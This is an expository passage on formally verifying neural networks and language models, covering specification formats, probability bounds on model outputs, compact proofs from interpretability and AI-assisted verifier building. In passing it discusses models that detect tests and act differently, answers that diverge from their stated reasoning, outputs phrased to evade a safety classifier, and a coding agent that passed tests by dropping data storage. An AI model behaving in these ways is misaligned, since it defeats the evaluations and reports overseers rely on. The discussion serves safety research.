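The first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. Anyone who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into a larger one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that merging stopped verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and meant that they checked the merged file instead of the one in use.

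Version 2.0 allows a specification to declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` introduces a second copy of the same network, which is needed to express monotonicity. The keyword `isomorphic-to` introduces a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version or one compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. The specification's author must now also choose a number type, and the type `real` explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding.

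In 2026, every benchmark on the competition's regular track had a specification in the new format, and some on the extended track existed only in that format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new specifications. The competition included monotonic and isomorphic versions of ACAS Xu. Verifiers have also checked monotonicity in networks that estimate how many database records match a query. These networks are part of the NN4Sys benchmark, whose networks have 33,000 to 37 million parameters and at most 308 varying inputs.

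Comparisons could help with models that recognise tests. Suppose that a prompt consists of a task x and a label for the setting. The model treats tests and real use alike if

$$\forall x:\quad f(x, \text{test}) = f(x, \text{use}).$$

This formula can be written without defining deception. Proving it would let evaluators trust that a model which behaves well on a test would do the same on that task in real use, though it would not show that the model behaves well. Similarly, if a developer compresses a model after testing it, proving the two versions equivalent could let the test results carry over to the compressed one.

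None of the competition's benchmarks includes this property for a language model, and the formula is much easier to write than to apply. A verifier could add or remove a fixed label, but AIAIAI.FYI says that inconsistencies in a test environment's data or tool responses can also reveal a test. The specification would have to cover every pair of prompts that differ only in such clues, and nobody can list those pairs.

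### From sentences to boxes of numbers

The competition's two sentence classifiers, one for users who ask whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical questions, come closest to a property about meaning. Their benchmark is called safeNLP, and Ladner and colleagues describe how its proposers built each specification. They took a sentence and changed some of its characters and words, and they used a language model, Vicuna, to rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, a network that encodes sentences as lists of numbers, turned each version $s_i$ into an encoding $e(s_i)$. The specification uses the smallest box that contains all the encodings, and requires

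$$\forall z \in \text{Box}\bigl(e(s_1), \dots, e(s_k)\bigr):\quad c_{\text{positive}}(z) > c_{\text{negative}}(z),$$

where the two scores come from the classifier and every original sentence belongs to the positive class. The classifiers are tiny, with 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled every specification, most of which were false.

The box can include points that don't share the sentence's meaning and leave out rewordings that do. Suppose each sentence is encoded as just two numbers, and two rewordings have the encodings (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box also contains (1, 0), which might correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning, so a counterexample there may not be a real mistake. A third rewording that nobody thought of might have the encoding (1.2, 0.5), which is outside the box, so a successful proof would not cover it.

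Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between real objects and a network's numbers the embedding gap. It appears even when an input can only be "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 and 1. Verifiers usually allow every number in between, even though a value like 0.97 has no meaning as an answer, because listing separate cases takes a lot of computation.

Engineers can close the gap if the encoding is a simple formula. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give the example of a car that has to stay on a road 6 metres wide despite a changing crosswind and a sensor that can be off by 0.25 metres. A neural network adjusts the car's sideways speed. A proof about the car's motion shows that it stays on the road if the network obeys one rule. Whenever the current sensor reading x and the previous one x′ are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output y must satisfy

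$$|y + 2x - x'| < 1.25.$$

The network does not receive metres, however. It receives each reading rescaled as (x + 4)/8. The tool Vehicle translates the rule automatically, so the verifier looks for two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 such that

$$16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \le 2.75 \quad\text{or}\quad 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \ge 5.25.$$

A reader could not guess from these numbers that the rule is about keeping a car on a road. But the translation is exact, so if no such inputs exist, the network satisfies the original rule.

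In safeNLP, Sentence-BERT replaces the rescaling formula. A proof about the question "are you a robot?" would have to cover the encodings of every way of asking it, and no formula gives that set.

### Probability bounds for one prompt

Proofs can reach full-size language models if they fix the prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a property. Their tool needs an oracle, a program that reads a complete response and labels it acceptable or unacceptable. For a prompt p, let $\mu_p(r)$ be the probability that the model writes the response r, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The tool bounds

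$$P(p) = \sum_{r \text{ acceptable}} \mu_p(r).$$

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses one token at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished branch. Suppose a response begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.7, "Sure" with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1.

1. BEAVER extends "Sorry" first. The model ends the response there nine times out of ten, so the complete response "Sorry" has probability 0.63. The oracle accepts it, and the lower bound on P rises from 0 to 0.63.
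2. BEAVER then extends "Sure". The model ends there three times out of four, which gives a complete response with probability 0.15. If the oracle rejects it, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.85.
3. The remaining branches have a total probability of 0.22, which is exactly the distance between the bounds.

The user also sets a tolerance ε, and the tool stops when every unresolved branch has a probability of at most ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one branch at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. The number of runs stays manageable because fewer than 1/ε branches of any given length can each have a probability above ε. With responses of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the tool extends fewer than 32,000 branches, however large the vocabulary.

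Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, far more than the networks in safeNLP. BEAVER can handle models this large because it runs them on exact inputs, without bounding any neurons. The researchers used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a bad response. They called a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable response was at least 90%, risky if it was lower, and open if the bounds could not establish either. The table gives the results for insecure code and toxic text, with a tolerance of 0.001 and at most 2,500 runs per prompt.

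| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. A baseline that sampled complete responses and added up their probabilities also gave sound bounds, but for toxic text BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline with less than a quarter of the runs. For insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many.

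A prompt can count as "safe" even if up to a tenth of the responses to it are unacceptable. That threshold is reasonable for comparing models, but it is very far from a guarantee that a model never gives an unacceptable response.

The bounds for one prompt also don't apply to other prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues extend them by drawing prompts at random from a large collection of requests and hostile instructions. For the third task, which tests whether a model reveals private email addresses, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for every model. The corresponding figures are at least 27% for insecure code, and between 14% and 90% for toxic text, depending on the model. (An introductory sentence in *BEAVER* gives 42% for all three tasks, which conflicts with the detailed results.) These statistical results cover only one collection, and an attacker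 can use prompts from outside it.

Response length is a harder limit. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 0.03. At 100 tokens this falls to about 0.00003, which is below the tolerance, so BEAVER would stop before resolving even the most likely response. A smaller tolerance would help, but the number of branches grows quickly.

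Another experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues comes close to the alignment question of whether a model's final answer follows its written reasoning. For each task, they sampled 50 chains of reasoning on each of ten prompts from two reasoning models, then bounded the answers that could follow each chain. On the coding task, some chains contained a draft that passed the security check. The final answer was still risky for 22% of those chains in one model and 49% in the other, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

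*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies an older technique, model checking, to the same sort of tree. Its tool, LLMChecker, treats each partial text as a state and passes the tree to a model checker. Users write properties in PCTL, a logic that can express statements such as "the probability of ever reaching a biased text is at most 1%". A separate function has to define bias, for instance by counting male and female terms.

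LLMChecker follows only the most likely tokens at each step, until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. It sends all other tokens to end states that it does not explore, so its results are exact for the reduced tree but not for the model. With α = 0.9, the explored part can hold as little as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability after ten tokens, and less if the limit k applies. A calculated probability of zero for biased text would therefore not show that the model never produces it. BEAVER avoids this problem by including unexplored text in its upper bound on the probability of acceptable text and excluding it from its lower bound.

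### Trying to write "never gives dangerous instructions"

A first attempt at this specification might be that, for every prompt p and every response r that the model can produce, r contains no dangerous instructions. Taken literally, this is false for any language model that samples from its full range of tokens. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so such a model can in principle write any text at all. The developer can either restrict the model to its most likely tokens or replace "never" with a small probability δ:

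$$\forall p:\quad \Pr_{r \sim M(p)}\bigl[D(p, r)\bigr] \le \delta.$$

Here M(p) is the model's distribution over responses, and D(p, r) means that r is a dangerous response to p. If δ is one in a million, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could give a thousand dangerous answers daily without violating the specification.

The formula also has to hold for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long is

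$$(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}.$$

At two minutes per prompt, BEAVER cannot check this many prompts, and sampling does not solve the problem. If 300 randomly chosen prompts were all safe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of all prompts are unsafe, which could still be 10⁴⁹⁸ prompts. A proof would have to cover enormous sets of prompts at once, as the boxes do with sets of inputs for ACAS Xu.

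A specification cannot easily leave out the prompts that nobody would write. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so specifications often cover only small regions around known examples. For dangerous instructions, these regions would be a poor substitute, because an attacker will type nonsense if it works.

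That leaves D. Whether an answer is dangerous can depend on who is asking and what they already know. A nurse, for example, needs to know the lethal dose of a medicine, and several answers that are harmless separately might together describe a dangerous procedure. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. For toxic text, they use a classifier called Detoxify and reject any response that scores 0.5 or higher at any point. They state that their guarantees are relative to the chosen oracle.

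Suppose that a developer does the same for danger, with a classifier C, and somehow proves that C flags the model's answers with probability at most δ for every prompt. To reach the original claim, the developer also needs

$$\forall p, r:\quad D(p, r) \Rightarrow C(p, r),$$

which says that the classifier flags every dangerous answer. This is another global property of a neural network, over even more text than before because it includes the responses. It also still contains D, the term that the classifier was supposed to replace. The proof about the language model may be perfectly valid, but the hard question is now about the classifier.

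Certified training, which uses the proof as a training target, could make matters worse. If the property is "C does not flag the answer", the network can satisfy it by becoming harmless or by phrasing dangerous answers in ways that C misses. C could then fail on the answers this training produces, even if it worked well on ordinary ones.

Exact rules avoid the difficulty. In BEAVER's email task, a response is unacceptable if it contains any of 3,294 listed addresses. A program can check this without interpreting the response, so it is the closest equivalent to a run-time error in these experiments. Developers could write similar rules about forbidden commands or the files an agent may open. But a model could still reveal an address without breaking the rule by writing "at" instead of "@".

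Deception is harder still, because the words alone cannot settle it. A false answer may be an honest mistake, so the specification has to refer to what the model takes to be true. VNN-LIB 2.0 does provide the grammar for this. Its `declare-hidden` keyword lets a specification constrain values inside a network, so one could write

$$\forall x:\quad z(x) > 0.5 \Rightarrow \text{the model does not assert } s,$$

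where z is an internal value that exceeds 0.5 when the model represents the statement s as false. The formula is useful only if some z reliably has that meaning, which depends on how large models represent what they know.

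## Whether large models have structure that a proof can use

Feret could design the filter domain because control engineers had put filters into the code and chosen coefficients that keep the outputs bounded. Nobody deliberately builds anything like that into a language model. Training may still produce regular structure, but someone has to find it in the weights and state it precisely enough for a verifier to use.

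Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such structure by trying to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out and which parts carry out each step. They usually test an explanation on examples, so it can be convincing without being a proof.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an explanation of this kind into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward neurons. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

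The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 17, 50, 3, 22, nearly all the weight goes to 50. The hard inputs are those with numbers close in value, such as 50 and 49.

The proof must establish a global property, a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. People first prove that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The program then computes a bound from one model's weights, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes counts as the length of the proof.

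The longest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the way attention combines numbers. Suppose we ignore the order of the inputs and fix the largest number, the last number (which supplies the query) and one wrong answer. The model prefers the right answer to that wrong one exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} w(t_i)\,m(t_i) > 0.$$

Here $t_i$ are the four input numbers, $w(t)$ is the weight of $t$ before the head rescales the weights to add up to 1, and $m(t)$ measures how strongly $t$ favours the right answer. Each number contributes its own term, so the sum for 17, 50, 3, 22 is the average of the sums for 17, 50, 17, 22 and for 3, 50, 3, 22. If the model gets those last two inputs right, it also gets 17, 50, 3, 22 right, so the program only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. The program accounts for the order of the numbers by assuming the worst order.

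Still shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. A number's weight hardly depends on the last number, so the program can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case within the group. The results below are averages over the 151 models, and v is the number of possible input values.

| Proof | Operations | Growth with v | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
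| Run every input | 140 trillion | v⁵ | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 34 million | v³ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | v² | 70.2% |
| Small numbers grouped, without the averaging trick | 2 million | v² | 34.9% |

The growth rates matter more than the operation counts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, v² is 2.5 billion and v³ is 125 trillion.

The averaging trick doubles the guarantee at almost no cost. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to vary two quantities at a time. Let f = 10y and g = z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the two minima use different values of y. If the program first moves the average of g over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first part, it gets

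$$\min_y\,(10y + 0.5 - 10y) + \min_z\,(z - 0.5) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.$$

Intervals lose the same kind of dependence between quantities. The trick works when g depends mainly on y. The researchers knew where to apply it because they had studied how the model computes.

Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm by studying one model, and the resulting proofs worked on all 151. This is the closest known parallel to Feret's ellipse, since the filter domain also worked on filters that nobody had inspected. The bounds were tighter for models that followed the assumed algorithm more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source.

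Interpretability would benefit from such a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In a compact proof, a wrong explanation weakens the bound but cannot make it false, because the program's bound is valid for any weights.

### Errors with no reason to cancel

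The fall from 95% to 70% comes from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to allow for their worst possible effect.

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. The product is very nearly a simple matrix that depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. Multiplying the full matrices takes many operations, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix first. Each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

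A few lines of algebra explain why two terms partly cancel in Feret's filter. In the transformer, the small errors may stay small only because they happen not to align, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for this. If they are right, better interpretability alone would not make proofs about large networks short, because part of what keeps the networks accurate would have no compact description.

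The evidence is limited to one layer and a toy task. Proofs about language models could be harder than it suggests, because a language model has many more places for errors to build up, or easier, because researchers have had little time to look for better methods. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not understand how the head copies 64 different numbers through a list of only 32 values.

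### Certifying where an attention head looks

Interpretability researchers often report a narrower kind of finding, that a head gives most of its attention to a particular token, such as an earlier occurrence of the same name. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that this stays true when the numbers encoding the input change slightly.

Constrained polynomial zonotopes describe sets as ordinary zonotopes do but, among other things, also allow noise terms to be multiplied together. If q = 1 + e and k = 1 − e, with e between −1 and 1, the product qk is 1 − e², which lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic would give [0, 4]. Keeping such products suits attention scores, which are products of queries and keys.

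Second, they can include equations, such as the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds put the first token's weight in [0.45, 0.7], the second's in [0.2, 0.5] and the third's in [0.15, 0.4]. The first two ranges overlap, so on their own they do not show that the first token always gets more weight than the second. But since the three weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.15, the second can be at most 0.4, which is always less than the first.

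The table shows how often each method certified that the same token keeps the most attention. The third column gives the share of cases in which random search and attacks found no counterexample, which is roughly the most that any sound method could certify.

| Model and layer | Permitted change | No counterexample found | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
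| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

Only the GPT-2 first-layer result in this table is strictly a proof. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues replace everything below with a linear function plus an error term, which they estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor. They call all the results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sample can miss the worst case. They also give a formula for a guaranteed error limit, but on a small four-layer test model that limit was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, so certificates that used it would probably be much rarer.

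The same caution applies to the results for complete models. In 45 of 50 cases, the method certified that GPT-2's most likely next token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. When the comparison included the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it certified 20 of 50.

The permitted changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are also tiny, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other text. Zhang and colleagues also tried a much larger region on BERT-tiny, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. In that region, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases, and the other in 0% to 57%.

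Within these limits, certification can make an interpretability finding more precise. Earlier research had identified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name and a permitted change of 0.0005, the method certified one head's attention on all 60 and the other's on only one. Zhang and colleagues describe this gap as invisible to ordinary inspection. That slightly overstates the case, because the weaker head showed the expected pattern on only 36 of the 60 unaltered sentences, compared with all 60 for the other.

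Showing that an attention pattern is stable does little to establish a property of the model's behaviour. In a toy model with two heads, the head with the more stable attention was unnecessary, because the task required attention that depends on the input.

### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose to analyse a weighted automaton in place of the transformer. Such an automaton keeps a fixed number of values, called states, and multiplies them by a matrix $M_\sigma$ for each symbol σ it reads. Its output for the text $\sigma_1 \dots \sigma_n$ is

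$$f(\sigma_1 \dots \sigma_n) = \nu^{\top} M_{\sigma_1} \cdots M_{\sigma_n}\,\tau,$$

where ν and τ are fixed lists of numbers.

The translation from attention head to automaton has two steps. The first writes the head as a program. An attention head returns a weighted average, which a program can compute in one pass over the text by keeping a running numerator and denominator. The program needs the final token's query before it starts, so it works for only one query at a time. The second step builds a table whose entry in row p and column s is the output for text p followed by text s. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a linear combination of r suitable rows, then an automaton with r states computes the function exactly.

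Even some very simple heads have no exact automaton. Suppose a head gives every token equal weight and outputs the share of a's in the text. Let p be one a followed by m − 1 b's, and let s be n b's. The table entry for p and s is then 1/(m + n), and a table of these fractions has full rank at any size. No finite automaton can therefore match the head on texts of every length, although one with a few states can approximate this table very well because its entries vary smoothly.

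No one knows whether the tables of real language models are equally smooth. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation error for texts up to a chosen length, but they have not run the method on any real transformer. They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match a given automaton, but in the worst case the number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts.

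### What single neurons do

The most encouraging evidence about large models comes from researchers revising their view of neurons. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed in superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder.

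In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. That October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

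Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the word "John". In the paper's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

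*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, gives evidence of structure that a proof might use in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model could use these to tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

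*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be easier to describe neuron by neuron but still need a longer explanation overall.

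Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If so, concepts would interfere slightly with each other between layers even if the neurons had no superposition, and a proof would have to bound that interference.

### Why an understood neuron is not yet a bound

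Even if a neuron is correctly described as firing on mentions of Colorado, a verifier still needs an upper bound on its activation that holds for every input. The largest activation recorded in a large amount of text is not such a bound, because other text can exceed it. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This result is also good evidence that the descriptions are right.

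Rare behaviour causes the same problem. Tigges and colleagues found that their Colorado neuron has a rare second mode for "Tornado". A summary of the neuron could reasonably omit this mode, but a sound analysis has to cover every input, including rare ones.

The weak activations are harder to deal with. The 2.9% figure is an average over ordinary text, but a proof would have to bound the weak activations' combined effect on every text. In the Qwen model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 active neurons in a layer leaves 3,776 others. If each could move a given output by 0.01 in either direction, together they could move it by about 38, though the typical total would be only about 0.6 if their signs were random. Experiments measure something close to the random-sign total, but a proof without further information has to use the worst case. Gross and colleagues ran into the same structureless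 errors, but the Qwen model has about four million times as many parameters as theirs.

Neuron descriptions could still help a verifier the way Airbus's directives helped Astrée. An engineer could use a description to propose which neurons matter for a property or where to split the inputs, and the verifier would check the result. No one has yet done this on a large language model. Astrée's filter domain also needed an equation, which a description like "fires on Colorado" does not provide.

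Current work on neurons has more immediate goals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. As detectors, the neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now gives more weight to monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). This is a sensible response to urgent problems, but it leaves fewer people working on the complete explanations that a proof would need.

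### Estimating without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with structureless errors by estimating what typically happens instead of the worst case. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose rules for such estimates. The basic idea is to treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason why they are not, and then to revise the estimate. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, funded the work on compact proofs.

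For the 3,776 weak neurons, this approach would start from a total effect of about 0.6 instead of 38, so it would avoid the rapid growth of worst-case errors from layer to layer. Such an estimate could also be more informative than testing. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a billion, testing a million prompts will almost certainly miss the failure, but an estimate based on the model's mechanisms might catch it.

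When an analysis assumes that features are independent unless it has evidence otherwise, a missing fact can make its answer wrong, whereas in a sound analysis a missing fact only makes the answer less precise. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when two internal features are both active, and each is active on one prompt in a thousand. Treating them as independent gives a risk of one in a million. If the same prompts activate both, the true risk is one in a thousand, which is also the best bound a proof could give without knowing how the features are related.

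An attacker would look for prompts that activate both, so an estimate that is accurate over ordinary prompts can still offer little protection against attack. A proof over all inputs would be most valuable in that situation.

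## Whether AI labour removes the costs that held verification back

Astrée took four or five researchers about seven years to build, and Airbus engineers still needed the developers' help to remove some false alarms. AI can now do a lot of this kind of work, so verification may become affordable for systems that nobody would have tried to verify before. Donaldson, the Keystone member who left formal methods for testing, divides the difficulty of scaling formal methods into problems with proofs, tools, teams and algorithms, and expects AI to help a great deal with the first three but much less with algorithms.

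### Proofs, tools and teams

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person writes an argument and the software checks each step. The argument can be as intricate as necessary, but it can also be very long. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, are about 19 times as long as the kernel's C code. One study that Donaldson cites suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. Changing the program later can mean repairing much of the proof.

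Language models suit writing proofs because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. Donaldson had never used Lean, but with AI help he quickly completed a sizeable proof about the random generation of structured data. Evidence is also growing that models can repair proofs after a program changes.

Researchers often design a method for a simplified language, but a tool has to handle real software, which has macros, inline assembly and complicated build systems. With AI, it takes much less work to write the code that connects a method to real programs. Donaldson is less sure that AI will produce good software that lasts for years.

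Verification teams are hard to staff because few people know formal methods well. AI lowers the expertise needed to use these methods, but Donaldson suspects that people who ask a model whenever they get stuck will learn less, leaving fewer experts. That could matter for verifying neural networks if it calls for inventions like Astrée's filter domain, which took a deep understanding of both filters and abstract interpretation.

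### Why algorithms are different

An automatic verifier may have to search a number of states that grows exponentially with the size of the system. Donaldson points out that a clever language model cannot reduce this number. AI can help with related problems, such as solvers that fail to re-prove a program after someone renames a variable. An agent could keep adjusting settings and annotations until the proof works again.

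However, the number of states a verifier has to search also depends on its abstraction. Donaldson's own tool, GPUVerify, looks for data races in programs that run thousands of threads at once. A race involves only two threads, so GPUVerify analyses an arbitrary pair and assumes very little about the others. This leaves most threads out of the search, but it causes false alarms when a thread depends on data that others have written. Donaldson says the tool scaled as well as it did because of this abstraction, not because of any general advance in verification.

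Astrée's ellipses had a similar effect on the analysis of digital filters. So Donaldson's low expectations seem right for a fixed algorithm, but AI might still help by finding a better abstraction. Donaldson does expect AI to speed up research on algorithms, because trying out an idea now takes little effort.

### A verifier written in two months

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 neural network verification competition, is a good test of these expectations. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and call it "vibe-coded". *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as describing what one wants in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no review. Wehbe and Bak do not say in their description how much of the code they reviewed.

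Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, an optimisation solver, slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues report the results below. Each benchmark on the regular track contributes up to 100 points to the score. The table includes nnenum, an older verifier from the same laboratory.

| Regular track | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
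| Score | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 489.3 |
| Proofs | 1,982 | 1,947 | 683 |
| Counterexamples | 1,182 | 1,161 | 695 |
| Recorded errors | 1 | 0 | 58 |

Vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's score, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, was well behind with 1,813.6. On the extended track, Vibecheck scored 574 to the winner's 600. The comparison with nnenum, the laboratory's existing tool, is less fair because it ran without a GPU and entered about half as many benchmarks. Still, two months of AI-assisted work gave the laboratory a far more competitive tool.

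There is little sign that Vibecheck extended what verifiers can prove. Nearly all its methods already existed, and its developers describe only the GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". α,β-CROWN settled every instance on the extended track, so Vibecheck could have gone beyond it only on the 209 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN left open or got wrong. Vibecheck may have settled some of these, but it proved no more vision transformer properties than α,β-CROWN, and no tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

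This supports Donaldson's division quite well. AI greatly reduced the work needed to build a tool, and a very small team was enough, but the limits on what the tool could prove stayed roughly the same. The team also had unusual expertise. Bak had developed nnenum and proposed several of the competition's benchmarks, including VGG16. A team that did not know which methods to combine might have got much less from the same coding agent.

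### Checking a proof and trusting a verifier

Donaldson stresses that nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof. A proof assistant has a small core program that rejects any invalid step, so a model's mistakes can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, provided the core itself is correct.

The checker cannot tell whether the theorem is the right one. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always recovers the original:

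$$\forall x:\quad \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x.$$

A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy this formula too, without compressing anything. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests. An AI asked to prove an alignment property could exploit a gap in the specification in a similar way, and the proof would still be valid.

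A neural network verifier creates a different risk, because a "proved" verdict usually comes from a large program that may contain bugs. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, study the part of the VERAPAK verifier that cuts a region of inputs into pieces. In one example, it cuts a 10-by-8 rectangle into 16 equal pieces. If a bug dropped one piece, the verifier could declare the whole rectangle safe with a sixteenth of it unchecked.

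Davis and colleagues proved that the cutting algorithm always finishes and that the pieces cover the region exactly. But their proof is about a model of the algorithm that uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK is written in Python and rounds its results. They rely on testing to compare the model with the Python code.

Another solution is to make the verifier output a certificate that a simpler program can check. Consider the small network from earlier, with $x_1$ at most 0.6 and $x_2$ at most 0.7, where the property was that s never exceeds 1.9. The verifier split the problem into two cases:

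- If b ≥ 0, then $s = 2x_1 + 0.5$, so a violation needs $2x_1 > 1.4$. Multiplying $x_1 \le 0.6$ by 2 gives $2x_1 \le 1.2$, which is a contradiction.
- If b ≤ 0, then $s = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$, so a violation needs $x_1 + x_2 > 1.4$. Adding the two input limits gives $x_1 + x_2 \le 1.3$, which is again a contradiction.

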